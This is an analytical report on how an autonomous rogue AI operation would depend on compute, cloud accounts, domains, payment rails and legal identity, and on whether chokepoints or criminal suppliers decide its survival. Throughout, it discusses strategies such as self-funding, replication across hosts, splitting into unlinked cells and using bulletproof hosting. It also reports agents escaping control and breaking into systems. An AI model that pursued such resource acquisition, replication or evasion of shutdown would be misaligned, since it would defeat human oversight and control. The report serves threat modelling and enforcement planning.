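# Legal chokepoints that an autonomous rogue AI operation would still need to pass

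## What the question is and what a criminal business buys from the legal world

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out actions, such as writing code, sending messages or paying bills, without a person directing each step. Here, a rogue AI operation means one or more such agents that run, earn and spend with no human or organisation in control of them. This overlaps with loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". It is narrower because a rogue AI operation is a business that has to keep meeting its running costs.

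Human criminals who work online rent servers, register web addresses, open accounts and move money. They buy much of this from ordinary companies that have terms of service and respond to police inquiries. An AI operation would have no employees who could inform on it, which removes a classic weakness of gangs, but it would still need most of the same services. The questions are how tightly those needs would constrain it and whether the markets that already serve human criminals would serve it too. The answers depend largely on chokepoints, which are services that an operation needs and that so few firms supply that their refusal would stop or slow it.

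### What counts as a rogue AI operation

People usually picture a rogue AI operation starting with an escape. In one of the two threat models in *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), an agent copies itself out of its developer's systems and then gathers computing power and money. An operation could also start without an escape. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for people deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, and Dean Ball writes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that he has met people who intend to do this. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) raises the possibility that someone gives a trading agent its own wallet, lets it seal the keys inside protected hardware where nobody can extract them, and then dies. The agent keeps paying for its servers out of its earnings.

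*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definition of something close to this. A self-sovereign agent works without real-time oversight, acquires and spends its own resources, moves or copies itself between hosts, and adapts when conditions change. An agent that meets the first two conditions counts as a rogue AI operation here, and the other two determine how hard it would be to shut down. Such an agent need not break any law. It might have no owner and live on honest gig work, which is why Ball distinguishes "rogue" from "sovereign". A supplier would then have little reason to turn it away until it did something objectionable.

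A human criminal using AI is a different case from an AI operating on its own. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government bodies. These cases are evidence of what agents can do to a network, but they offer little evidence on whether an agent could get an account or a server with nobody behind it. Both involved a person who could sign up, pay and show a passport if asked, and who could also be arrested.

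Rogue operations are harder to distinguish from human-controlled ones when the person who launched the agents keeps taking the profit. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which all copies draw on one wallet that the developer can empty, so the developer still has some control over them. In another, each copy keeps a private wallet for its own upkeep and passes only the surplus to the developer. The developer still profits but can no longer cut off the agents' funds, so by the definition used here this is a rogue AI operation with a beneficiary.

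The term also excludes an agent that misbehaves while still running on its developer's computers. The OpenAI model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 at first looked like a sophisticated criminal group, according to *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026), but it ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout and somebody could have shut it down. The term also excludes the other threat model of Bollinger and colleagues, in which an agent with legitimate access to an institution's systems drifts from its operators' intentions. The institution pays the bills, so the agent has nothing to buy. If it started acquiring servers or funds outside the institution, it would begin to fit the term.

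### Holding the weights or renting the model

A language model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. An agent can run a copy of the weights on machines it controls. Or it can use an application programming interface (API) to send queries over the internet to a company that runs a model and charges for the text going in and out.

An agent that rents its model has little data to move. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by a blogger who writes as eggsyntax, looks at agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. These agents differ from one another in a handful of text files of about 50 kilobytes. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up roughly a terabyte. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the text files would transfer in a fraction of a second and the model's weights in about nine days.

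Running costs differ too. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives a price for one mid-sized open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It needs two H100 processors, which cloud providers rent out for 5 to 8 dollars an hour, or 120 to 192 dollars a day. The most capable models may need much more hardware. A rented-model agent can run from an ordinary laptop, and Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active one would spend around 75 dollars a day on model output.

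An agent that rents its model also depends on its account with the provider. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider logs the input, output, time, session and account for every call, at least for a while. The provider can warn the customer, slow the service down, suspend the account, or give the customer's details to the authorities under legal process. Many agents that use open-weight models have the same dependency, because they call the models through a hosting company that keeps similar logs. Only an agent that runs the weights on its own machines avoids monitoring by a provider, and Chocron and colleagues exclude that case.

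It is less clear how much needing an account constrains a rogue agent. Bollinger and colleagues say the most reliable structural detection point available is the small number of firms that serve the most capable models. But they concede that customers can currently get access to these models under a pseudonym, and the experts they interviewed warned that a rogue agent's traffic would be hard to tell from legitimate automated use. An agent cut off by one provider can also switch to another, as eggsyntax points out.

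### The five dependencies

**Compute** is processing hardware and the electricity to run it. Chip makers and their resellers sell the hardware outright, while data centres and cloud companies rent it by the hour. A seller can refuse a sale but has little control over the machine afterwards. A company that rents out a machine can switch it off, copy its disks and hand the records to police. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that monitoring by cloud companies does not cover computers that customers keep on their own premises. An agent would need somebody to take delivery of such computers and plug them in, though it might instead break into other people's machines and pay nobody.

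A **cloud account** is a contract that gives a customer access to rented servers, storage, email or a hosted model. The large suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and there are many smaller ones. Suppliers can refuse a sign-up, cap spending, suspend an account or delete its contents, and their login and payment records are useful to investigators. They can also run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies a customer's identity before or during service. KYC began in finance as a defence against money laundering, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes extending it to anyone using large amounts of cloud compute. A refused customer could still split its use across several providers or countries. Checks designed for a few big customers also work poorly for hosted models because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) observes, the provider receives a very large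 number of small, automated requests.

**Domain names** are the readable addresses of websites and email. A registry runs each ending, such as .com, and companies called registrars sell individual names to the public. A registrar can refuse or suspend a name, and a court can order the registry to point it at a police server. The contact details on file may well be false, though the payment record may be accurate. Investigators can also use public logs, without a warrant, to see which servers a name has pointed to and who has obtained security certificates for it. A fake shop or a phishing campaign goes through many names, while an agent selling freelance work on somebody else's platform may hardly need one.

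**Payment rails** are the systems that carry money: banks, card networks, payment processors, cryptocurrency exchanges and the blockchains themselves. Banks and processors can refuse an account, reverse a payment, freeze a balance and report the customer. Cryptocurrency can avoid some of this control, because whoever has the secret key to a self-custodial wallet controls the money without going through a company. Qu and colleagues consider such wallets necessary for an agent with no human identity. But many criminals and traders keep their funds in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar, which the issuer can often freeze. Exchanges that turn coins into bank money also commonly ask for identification. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that wallets do less for an agent than some claim, because they let it pay without human approval but don't stop whoever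 runs its servers from shutting them down.

**Legal identities** are the names under which the law lets someone hold an account, sign a lease or own a company. States issue them through passports and company registers, and commercial agents set up companies for a fee. A state can cancel a document or dissolve a company, and a firm that checks documents can reject them. Courts do not treat AI software as a legal actor, so a rogue AI operation would have to borrow, buy or invent a name. A borrowed name leads back to a person whom police can question. In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes giving AI agents permanent identifiers so that suppliers could blacklist the criminal ones and freeze their assets, but he adds that nobody is close to building this. Identity is probably the most basic of the five, because suppliers of the other four often ask for it.

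### Wall, price or evidence

A chokepoint can work in three ways. It is a wall if the agent needs the service, every supplier refuses, and no substitute exists. A chokepoint can still matter when one supplier is willing to serve the agent, because it can work in the other two ways. Arguments about rogue AI often miss this because they assume a chokepoint can matter only as a wall.

Where a more expensive substitute exists, a chokepoint raises the agent's costs without blocking it. Qu and colleagues write the condition for an agent to fund itself as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is expected revenue over some period and C is the total cost of model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Suppose an agent holding its own weights earns 200 dollars a day and pays the 120 to 192 dollars given above for its two processors. Leaving other costs aside, it can fund itself. If legal hosts refuse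 it and an illegal one charges half as much again, the bill rises to 180 to 288 dollars, and the agent can't cover it unless the bill is near the bottom of that range. Delay works in a similar way, since on Qu and colleagues' account a family of copies lasts only while new copies start up faster than existing ones are shut down.

A supplier can also provide evidence without refusing service. Chocron and colleagues propose one way this might work for an agent that runs on a rented model. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then asks the model provider to search a narrow window of its logs for that phrase, and a match identifies the account. How much more the investigator can find depends on linkage, the degree to which exposing one account or copy reveals others. Ten copies paying from one wallet, for example, have high linkage. This kind of evidence could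 help identify who is behind an attack, which emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Collecting evidence can also conflict with refusing service, because a provider that closes an account as soon as it suspects something may lose the trail.

### The two positions

One side holds that these needs would bind a rogue AI operation at least as tightly as they bind a human gang. Language models are expensive to run, which sets them apart from nearly all other software, as Hyperdimensional stresses. An agent of this kind has to find and pay for its own computing time, whereas a computer virus spreads at its victims' expense. The best suppliers are few. Growth requires more servers, more accounts and more spending, any of which somebody may notice. The agent also lacks things that even the lowest-ranking gang member has, such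 as a face to show a camera and a legal right to open a bank account.

The other side answers that illegal suppliers would fill the gap. Criminals already buy what they need from specialists, a trade known as crime-as-a-service. These specialists include bulletproof hosts, which rent out servers and ignore complaints and takedown requests, and money mules, who let stolen funds pass through their accounts. Sellers who ask human strangers no questions would presumably treat an AI the same way. An AI can also run across many providers and jurisdictions, and Qu and colleagues conclude that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". *Beyond Training* cites an argument by Alexander that capable open-weight models make cloud chokepoints partly obsolete, since running them does not depend on a few big companies. Some people would also help such an agent for pay or out of conviction.

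Part of the disagreement is about scale. A single agent on one rented server needs only one careless supplier, and even a firm believer in chokepoints might grant that it could find one. An operation filling whole data centres would need more than that, and the phrase about prevalence allows for chokepoints that keep rogue operations few and poor. Other disagreements are harder to resolve. Pressure on legal firms would reach the agent indirectly if its illegal suppliers rent from those firms, but it might never reach the agent if they don't, or if they replace what they lose within days.

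### What kinds of evidence exist

The costs of illegality are the expenses and limits a business bears because it cannot use courts, banks, open hiring and public contracts. Economic theory can indicate which of these costs should shrink when software replaces staff, but not by how much. Published arguments about rogue AI help mainly by showing which factual assumptions their conclusions depend on. Statutes and contracts set out what a supplier must check or may refuse, but they don't establish what it does in practice.

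Studies of cybercrime are better evidence of what happens in practice. They can show where criminals rely on legitimate firms and what the illegal substitutes cost, although these criminals are people, with identity papers and friends. Takedowns, in which authorities seize or block a server, domain, account or market, come closest to an experiment, because researchers can count what disappeared and how much of it reappeared elsewhere, which they call displacement. Tests of AI systems can show whether an agent can open an account or rent a server, though usually against weaker defences than a real supplier would have. Agents already at large in 2025 and 2026 are the most direct evidence, but there are few cases, and in many of them a human was still paying some of the bills.

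## Which costs of illegality automation removes

Economists who study illegal businesses find that they mostly stay small, largely because staff are dangerous to their employers. Peter Reuter, an economist who worked at the RAND Corporation, studied bookmaking, loansharking and "numbers" (an illegal lottery) in New York in the 1970s, using police files, confiscated records and interviews with police, prosecutors and informants. *Disorganized Crime* (1983), his book on the subject, describes small firms, many of them marginal and short-lived, whereas the usual view was that the Mafia controlled these trades through violence. If the danger from staff keeps such firms small, an operation without staff might grow much larger.

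### Why illegal firms stay small

Reuter set out the theory in *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), an essay for the US National Institute of Justice. He starts from three consequences of making a trade illegal. Courts will not enforce its contracts, police can seize its assets, and everyone in it risks prison. So everyone tries to limit how many people know what they do. A heroin wholesaler may use a go-between to hire the people who dilute the drug, so that they never learn his name. By splitting up the work, he loses the economies of scale of a legal firm. He can't advertise without also alerting the police, and he can't easily borrow. Customers are also a danger, since most investigations start with them.

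The theory predicts that a firm will be smaller than if its trade were legal, but not how much smaller. It also needs some adjustment for a rogue AI operation. Nobody can imprison software, so one of the three consequences applies only to any humans who help. But an operation that does honest freelance work still can't sue a client who refuses to pay, because courts don't recognise it as a party. *The Gozi group*, a case study of a malware gang by Lusthaus, van Oss and Amann, also points out that there is less research on cybercriminal firms than on the forums where they trade.

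Savings could matter a lot because illegal firms don't have much money to spare. Reuter and Tonry (2020) describe such organisations in *Organized Crime* as "not enormously profitable".

### Wages, theft and training

Illegal work pays a premium for risk, but the premium can be small. By Reuter's figures, a clerk in a New York numbers business in the mid-1970s might earn 200 dollars a week, against about 175 for a bank teller. The clerk got no benefits but probably paid no tax either. *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (Levitt and Venkatesh, 2000) likewise found that gang members earned somewhat more on average than they could have earned legally, but that the dangers outweighed the extra pay. They stayed in the gang mainly because they hoped to get rich later.

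Automation removes this premium for any work that software can do, but by Reuter's figures only 25 of the clerk's 200 dollars were a cost of illegality. The other 175 were ordinary pay, which a legal firm would also save by replacing a teller with software. The premium probably matters more as a limit on growth. Each worker is a threat to the others, so Reuter expects that an employer who puts more people in one place will have to pay all of them more. An operation that adds copies of an agent avoids this increase.

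Theft by staff is hard to stop when the work is secret. Reuter describes Angelo de Carlo, a New Jersey mafioso whose office the authorities bugged in the 1960s. De Carlo suspected that the manager of one of his numbers businesses was cheating him and tried several times to check, but he never punished the man. An agent has no private life to spend stolen money on, and another program can check every payment it makes. It can still lose money by making mistakes, and Qu and colleagues point out that early ones can carry through a long task because an agent relies on its own previous output. An outsider might also trick it into sending funds or steal the key to its self-custodial wallet, and the operation could not then ask a bank to reverse the payment or call the police. Automation therefore reduces losses from theft, but the remaining thefts may be harder to recover from.

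Automation reduces the cost of training workers the most. Reuter argues that illegal employers have little reason to train people who may be unreliable or in prison by next year. One undercover policeman rose quickly in an illegal numbers business and attributed this to being punctual. A new copy of an AI agent starts with all the skills of the original. Keeping those skills current is harder because websites and defences change. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent that modifies itself can get worse at things it used to do well.

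Distance also matters less. The illegal firms Reuter described tended to be local, partly because a boss couldn't watch staff in another city and feared phone taps. Software can supervise other software anywhere with an internet connection. But operating in more places still brings in more police forces, each with its own reason to investigate.

### The dull work of keeping a service running

Much of the labour in cybercrime is routine upkeep. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) draws on posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and on eleven interviews with people who ran booters, which are websites that sell attacks that knock other sites offline. The largest booters use dozens of rented servers. Somebody has to set these up, keep them secure, avoid bans by hosting companies and move everything when a host shuts the service down. Somebody also has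 to help customers whose payments fail. Forums need moderators to approve posts and remove spammers, and the moderators are often paid about 20 dollars a month.

Few people are both able and willing to manage a booter's servers, and the booter can quickly lose its reputation when they quit. They quit because the work is tedious and earns them little respect from other hackers. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that people leave cybercrime far more often through burnout than through the justice system. Most of these groups had not automated the work because they lacked the technical skill.

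AI agents could plausibly take over the work of managing servers. The savings would be trivial at wages of 20 dollars a month, but an operation would no longer depend on a few server managers who might quit. When authorities close a service, its staff have to redo the tedious work, and some of them give up. Agents would not give up out of boredom, but the operation would still have to pay for each move and find another host willing to accept it.

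### The informant arithmetic

Suppose each member of a gang informs with probability 0.02 in a given year, independently of the others. All n members stay quiet with probability 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that at least one informs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 18% for 10 members, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. The average wait for the first informant is about five years with 10 members, one year with 50 and six months with 100. The 2% is only an illustration, but any fixed rate gives the same pattern.

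Reuter writes that employers can lower the rate of informing by paying well for loyalty, making threats and hiring relatives. Threats also cost money, because innocent staff want compensation for the risk that the boss will punish the wrong person. The supply of relatives is limited. A gang can also reduce the damage each informant does by telling its members less, as the heroin wholesaler does.

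An operation with no staff has no members who could inform on it, so n is zero and so is that risk. But n can instead count the operation's accounts with suppliers. Any account might expose the operation if the supplier notices something odd, receives a complaint or answers a police request. With 100 accounts, each with a 2% chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one is exposed is again 87%. What happens next depends on how the accounts are linked. The table assumes that investigators shut down every account they can reach from the first, and that the operation replaces nothing until the year ends.

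| How the 100 accounts are linked | Average number lost in a year | Chance of losing all of them |
|---|---:|---:|
| No account leads to any other | 2 | practically zero |
| Ten groups of ten, linked only within each group | 18 | practically zero |
| Every account leads to all the others | 87 | 87% |

Links in a real operation would be less regular. Suppose that each account investigators find leads them to k new ones on average. In a large operation with k below 1, they tend to run out of leads after about 1/(1 − k) accounts, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. With k above 1, one exposure can bring down much of the operation. Near that threshold, a small change in linkage could therefore make a large difference to how much of the operation the police find.

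An operation can make its copies harder to link by giving each one its own wallet, host and name, but it then has to set up and pay for these separately and loses the savings from running everything together. The heroin wholesaler makes much the same trade-off. Even with separate wallets, if the copies pass their surplus to a developer, those transfers could link them again on a public blockchain.

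An annual rate of 2% may also be too low for accounts. A hosting company has no loyalty to its customer, and an agent can't use threats or family ties to keep it quiet. If 20 accounts each have a 10% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 88%, about the same as for 100 gang members at 2% each. So an operation could have no staff and still face about the same chance of exposure as the gang.

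### Whether software can inform

Software won't inform on an operation out of resentment or for a lighter sentence, but investigators can learn a lot by examining it. Records can do great damage even to human gangs. In February 2022 a Ukrainian security researcher responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine by leaking the internal chats of Conti, a ransomware gang that locked victims' computers and demanded payment. *Money Over Morals* (2023) analyses the leak of more than 168,000 messages, which included members' Bitcoin addresses and details of who did what and how the gang recruited.

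Automation makes it harder to avoid keeping incriminating records. Human criminals can keep much of their business in their heads, and Reuter notes that illegal firms write down as little as they can. An agent that works for weeks or months has to store a record of what it is doing, and according to Qu and colleagues, it must take its keys, policies and memory along when it moves to a new host. Police who seize the host might find all of these.

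Investigators could also run a seized copy in staged situations, resetting it and trying again as often as they liked. Its answers to questions would be weak evidence, since language models make things up, but its behaviour might show how the other copies choose suppliers or respond to losing a server. An operation could protect itself by encrypting its disks, giving each copy only the information it needs and deleting copies when they finish a job. Investigators can't question a deleted copy as they could a former employee. A well-designed operation might therefore leave less evidence than a gang does, but a careless one could leave a record of nearly everything it did.

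Identical copies also tend to fail in the same way. Once investigators know which habit gave one copy away, they can look for it elsewhere, even if no wallet or server connects the copies. The formula wrongly assumes that these exposures are independent. In an extreme case, 100 accounts are safe except for one shared flaw, which investigators have a 2% chance of discovering each year. The yearly chance of any exposure then falls from the formula's 87% to 2%, but discovering the flaw exposes all 100 accounts. Using different models and instructions would reduce this danger but make copying less convenient.

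An agent may also need to hire people to receive a package or pass an identity check, and platforms where agents can do this already exist. These workers may not know whom they work for. The same was true of some Conti employees, whose managers had to deal with staff unaware that the business was illegal. Such workers can't explain the whole operation, but they can still tell police which account paid them and where they sent the goods.

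A helper may have less to gain by talking to police. Reuter assumes that police let minor figures off lightly in return for evidence against more important ones. If no human runs the operation, a money mule has no boss to give up and may be the most senior person police can arrest. Helpers might therefore inform less often, but they might also want more pay for taking all of the blame.

### Partners, outside money and suppliers

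Partners in an illegal firm can't take each other to court, and they can check that they are getting their share only from records the firm would prefer not to keep. Two copies of a model with the same instructions have less reason for conflict, and they can check a common ledger. This holds as long as their goals stay the same. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents whose top-level goals stay fixed, and regard agents that rewrite their own goals as poorly understood. Copies that kept their own earnings and changed their own goals could end up competing with each other.

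An AI operation would still have disputes with outsiders. It can't sue a supplier who takes its money and disappears, and it would have a harder time than a gang building a reputation for violence to deter cheating. It could use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive, but then it would have to trust the third party.

Reuter considers the lack of outside finance possibly the most important influence on how illegal markets work. He gives three reasons why illegal firms struggle to borrow. They have no audited books to show a lender. They can't offer good collateral, because the lender can't go to court to recover an asset that the borrower is using. The loan is also, in effect, to the founder, and may never be repaid if the founder dies or is arrested. Lenders who can't tell careful borrowers from reckless ones charge everyone a high rate, so the careful ones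 stop borrowing.

Automation helps mainly with the last of the three reasons. An operation whose copies can replace one another might outlive its founder and so have more time to grow, whereas Reuter's illegal firms often ended when the founder left. In place of books, a lender could inspect the operation's payments on a public blockchain, but so could the police. The operation could lock up cryptocurrency as collateral, but then it couldn't spend those coins on servers. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, observe that cybercrime start-ups have no major source of outside capital, and replacing staff with software doesn't directly change that.

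How much this matters depends on profits. Reuter notes that a heroin importer could double his capital with each successful deal and so hardly needed a loan. A numbers business earned less on each dollar and had to hold reserves of perhaps six months' gross earnings in case a popular number won. An AI operation that rents servers by the hour needs little capital to start, but it would grow slowly unless its profits were high.

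Of the costs of illegality, automation does least to reduce the risk that a supplier will expose the operation to the police. Reuter notes that a supplier in trouble with the police can offer them the names of customers. Drug enforcement agencies set up undercover air transport firms to catch marijuana importers who needed a pilot. Online criminals face the same risk. One booter provider told Collier and colleagues that 70% of his attack capacity came from other sites, and that if the police bothered him he would "just send the cops to them".

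An autonomous AI operation could write its own software and manage its own servers instead of hiring criminal specialists, which would remove some of the people who might expose it. It would still depend on others for data centres, domain registries and passports, which it can't produce by writing code. These suppliers are the hardest to replace, and the operation would need more from them as it grew.

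### Human criminals can use the same models

Human criminals can make nearly all of these savings too. Hughes and colleagues imagine a "crime-gang-in-a-box", a set of AI agents that lets one person run a business that used to need a team. They don't expect it to remove human labour entirely, because improvised tools break, and the police and technology companies keep changing their defences.

So far adoption has been slower than that. Hughes and colleagues examined 97,895 discussion threads from cybercrime forums, from November 2022 to December 2025. They found almost no discussion of using agents for the logistics of crime, such as setting up servers or cashing out, and no market for agents that did this work. Coding assistants mostly helped people who could already program, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts. In the first half of 2026, coding with Claude became common on the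 forums, and some users discussed agents, mainly for administrative chores and running bots.

These forums are open to anyone, so the study could miss closed groups that are further ahead. Slow adoption is also weak evidence about what agents can do. Earlier groups failed to automate their chores because they lacked skill, and an AI operation with capable agents would not have that problem.

Still, a human criminal can get much of the apparent advantage of having no staff. Under the assumptions above, a gang of 50 has a 64% chance of an informant each year. If one member replaces the other 49 with AI agents, nobody is left to inform on that person, so removing the last human doesn't reduce this risk any further. It does leave police with nobody to arrest, but the operation also loses someone who can pass an identity check and open new accounts when the old ones close.

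Both kinds of operation also leave traces with the companies whose models they rent. Hughes and colleagues note that police could use chatbots to watch what criminals do, and some forum users worry about this. Either kind can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

Cheaper labour may not raise profits if everyone has it. Since January 2026, forum users have complained of falling prices for software work and of finishing AI-assisted projects that they couldn't sell. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI coding has become a new baseline for these criminals and has not multiplied their profits. A rogue AI operation selling the same services would face the same prices and would have to pay for its computing power out of the remaining margin.

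## The argument over whether money can be turned into compute

A rogue AI operation that earns money still has to find someone who will sell it computing power. The first full public argument about how hard that would be took place in 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. It started in the comments on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024).

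### The 2024 debate

Segerie described replication as a few routine steps in which an AI opens a cloud account, pays for a machine, installs its weights and starts a copy. If a suitable processor costs 1 dollar an hour, the AI has to earn that much steadily. Once it can, each copy can pay for more copies, and their number grows exponentially until something limits it. Segerie expected the number to level off eventually, but still compared the result to an endemic virus, because a copy could lie dormant on somebody's computer and start up again after a clean-up.

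The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote the main reply. He expected such agents to live on the fringes of society and spend much of their effort fighting off attempts to find them. He thought it would be relatively easy to stop them paying for compute, though hard to stop them committing crimes. An operation spending millions of dollars on compute would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which the authorities have many ways of detecting. He also argued that doing more work would make the agents easier to notice, and that they would fall behind the leading AI companies because they would have to improve as fast with far less hardware.

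Hjalmar Wijk, who had worked on testing AI models, disagreed about the compute. Assuming the agents already had money, he listed three remaining tasks: buying or renting processors, setting them up if no cloud company did so, and evading anyone trying to shut the agents down. He thought they could get processors because there are many untracked gaming and data-centre chips worldwide, and some sellers barely check identity. Human intermediaries could also buy hardware for them. He added that some data-centre operators would ask few questions, and that a small installation could fit in an ordinary office building. To avoid a shutdown, he suggested, the operation could split into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security. Wijk noted that insurgent groups and hacker networks have been very hard to eliminate completely.

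But Wijk agreed that governments could limit how large rogue operations grew, and he did not claim that these operations could get even 5% of the world's AI processors. He expected their position to worsen over time, as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. He argued only that agents of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down entirely, even if the world tried hard.

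Ngo and Wijk were closer than they first appear. Ngo was mostly talking about operations big enough to matter to the future of AI, and Wijk about whether any would survive. They disagreed about how much a small surviving operation matters. Ngo compared it to North Korea's weapons programme, which he considered a much smaller problem than rivalry between the great powers. Another participant worried that capable agents at large could undermine a future agreement to slow AI development, and guessed that they might make such an effort 20% less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could also restrict rogue agents.

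The debate also exposed an assumption that somebody would want to refuse an AI customer. One participant knew of no law anywhere that forbids an autonomous AI from existing if it otherwise obeys the law, and pointed out that a global hunt would need the cooperation of dozens of countries. That participant put the chance of humanity hunting down all such agents at around 60%. If the agents caused little visible harm, many suppliers might treat them as ordinary customers.

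Neither side had much data. The most concrete evidence in the thread was one person's remark that they had just rented three servers, each with eight H100 processors, without a KYC check. This was a single case with a human customer, but three such servers are about what a very large model needs to run.

### The cost of running one large model

Segerie's figure of 1 dollar an hour was for one processor, but the largest open-weight models do not fit on one. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, each stored in 4 bits (half a byte), has 1.4 terabytes of weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone require 18 H100s, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. These processors usually come in servers of eight, so the operation would rent three servers, or 24 processors.

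At 2.50 dollars an hour per processor, that costs 60 dollars an hour, 1,440 dollars a day or about 43,000 dollars a month. This rate is the low end of the range given earlier, 5 to 8 dollars an hour for two H100s. At the high end, 4 dollars per processor, it would cost 96 dollars an hour. So an operation that wanted to hold its own copy of a model this size would need to earn 60 to 96 times what Segerie supposed, before paying for anything else.

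Smaller models cost much less to run. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, a 2026 model whose developer reports a running cost of about $1 an hour in some configurations. Segerie's number is therefore still realistic for an agent that uses a cheaper model on a host's shared servers. Combining a very large model with private hardware is expensive.

Part of the reason is that a server can answer many requests at once, and a single agent leaves most of that capacity idle. Wijk roughly estimated how large this effect could be, using a hypothetical model of about 10 trillion parameters split across 20 servers of eight H100s each. Each server would handle some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next. He wanted to know whether ordinary data-centre internet, at 1 gigabyte a second, would be fast enough to connect them.

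In Wijk's example, a server has to pass on about 32 kilobytes for each token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. A link that carries 1 gigabyte a second could then handle about 30,000 tokens a second, which Wijk halved to be realistic. At 15,000 tokens a second, the processors would run at roughly 20 to 25% of their capacity, and he judged the arrangement borderline but probably workable. An operation might therefore manage without a purpose-built AI data centre, whose owners are few and easy to find. It could not spread a model like this across people's homes, because a home connection of 10 megabits a second would carry fewer than 40 tokens a second, about enough for one agent.

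On the same estimate, 160 processors at 2.50 dollars an hour each cost 400 dollars an hour. If each agent uses 50 tokens a second, the servers can support 300 agents, at 1.33 dollars an hour each. The true cost is probably higher, because agents also have to read long documents. Still, an operation could get close to Segerie's price even with a huge model, as long as it had paying work for hundreds of agents at a time. Running that many agents would push it towards the size at which Ngo expected somebody to notice.

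### Four levels of independence

Paying one month's bill does not make an operation hard to stop. Qu and colleagues separate the steps by describing four levels of agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | How somebody could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks, with accounts and computing power from a sponsor | End the program or cancel its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Holds money and earns enough to cover its costs | Shut down its host or close its account |
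| 3. Replicating | Starts copies on new hosts and passes on its keys, policies and memory | Shut down copies faster than it replaces them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also changes its methods and code when conditions change | The same, while it adapts to each countermeasure |

The argument about compute concerns the step from level 2 to level 3. A level 2 agent may have plenty of money and still stop working as soon as its only host shuts it down. Qu and colleagues call this the choke point of level 2. To get past it, the agent must be able to buy a second place to run before it loses the first, and to keep doing so. If every purchase requires an identity that the agent can't supply, its savings are of little use.

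An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue at least covers its operating cost, the break-even condition introduced earlier. Evidence that agents can do this was weak when Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of real freelance projects, on which the agent Manus completed only 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. Agents have improved quickly since. They also point out that no thorough benchmark measures both what an agent earns and what it spends on the same work. This matters because an agent can finish a job and still lose money on it.

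One example is an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour over 168 hours. That would just cover a model that costs $1 an hour, but only 2% of the bill for 24 processors. The margin would disappear if the agent had to pay for tools, storage or failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues accept that costs could exceed revenue for now, but argue that an agent does not need to be good at everything or profitable all the time. It could make money in a narrow line of work and live on its reserves between jobs. This is plausible for a cheap model. An agent with its own 24 processors would need $43,000 in reserve to get through an idle month, unless it gave up the servers and stored its weights.

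### When copies outrun takedowns

The second condition governs level 3. Qu and colleagues write it as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, which means a family of copies persists if new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down. They give no numbers, but an example shows how the condition depends on money.

Suppose each copy earns 2,000 dollars a day after running costs and spends all of it on new copies. Suppose also that setting up a copy costs 50,000 dollars, which might include deposits, payments to human helpers and failed attempts. Each copy funds 2,000/50,000 = 0.04 new copies a day. If each copy has a 5% chance of being shut down each day, the population shrinks by about 1% a day and halves in roughly ten weeks. If setting up a copy costs only 25,000 dollars, each one funds 0.08 new copies a day, and the population grows by about 3% a day and doubles in a little over three weeks.

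At a takedown rate of 0.05 a day, a copy lasts 20 days on average and nets 40,000 dollars in that time, which has to cover the cost of its replacement. The operation therefore shrinks if setting up a copy costs more than 40,000 dollars. If stricter checks raised that cost from 25,000 to 45,000 dollars, the operation would shrink even if every copy could still find a willing supplier.

Higher rent has a similar effect. A copy that pays $1,440 a day for its processors and makes a daily profit of $2,000 must earn $3,440 a day, about 120 times what the blogging agent earned. If legal hosts refused it and an illegal one charged 50 percent more, its daily rent would rise to $2,160 and its profit would fall to $1,280. With a set-up cost of $25,000, it could then fund 0.051 new copies a day, barely matching the takedown rate.

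Growth would also slow without new enforcement. More copies competing for the same kind of work would lower what each one earns, and more accounts would attract more attention. At a set-up cost of $25,000, growth stops when daily profit per copy falls to $1,250. This fits Segerie's guess that the number of copies would level off. A family of copies could therefore meet the persistence condition and still stay small.

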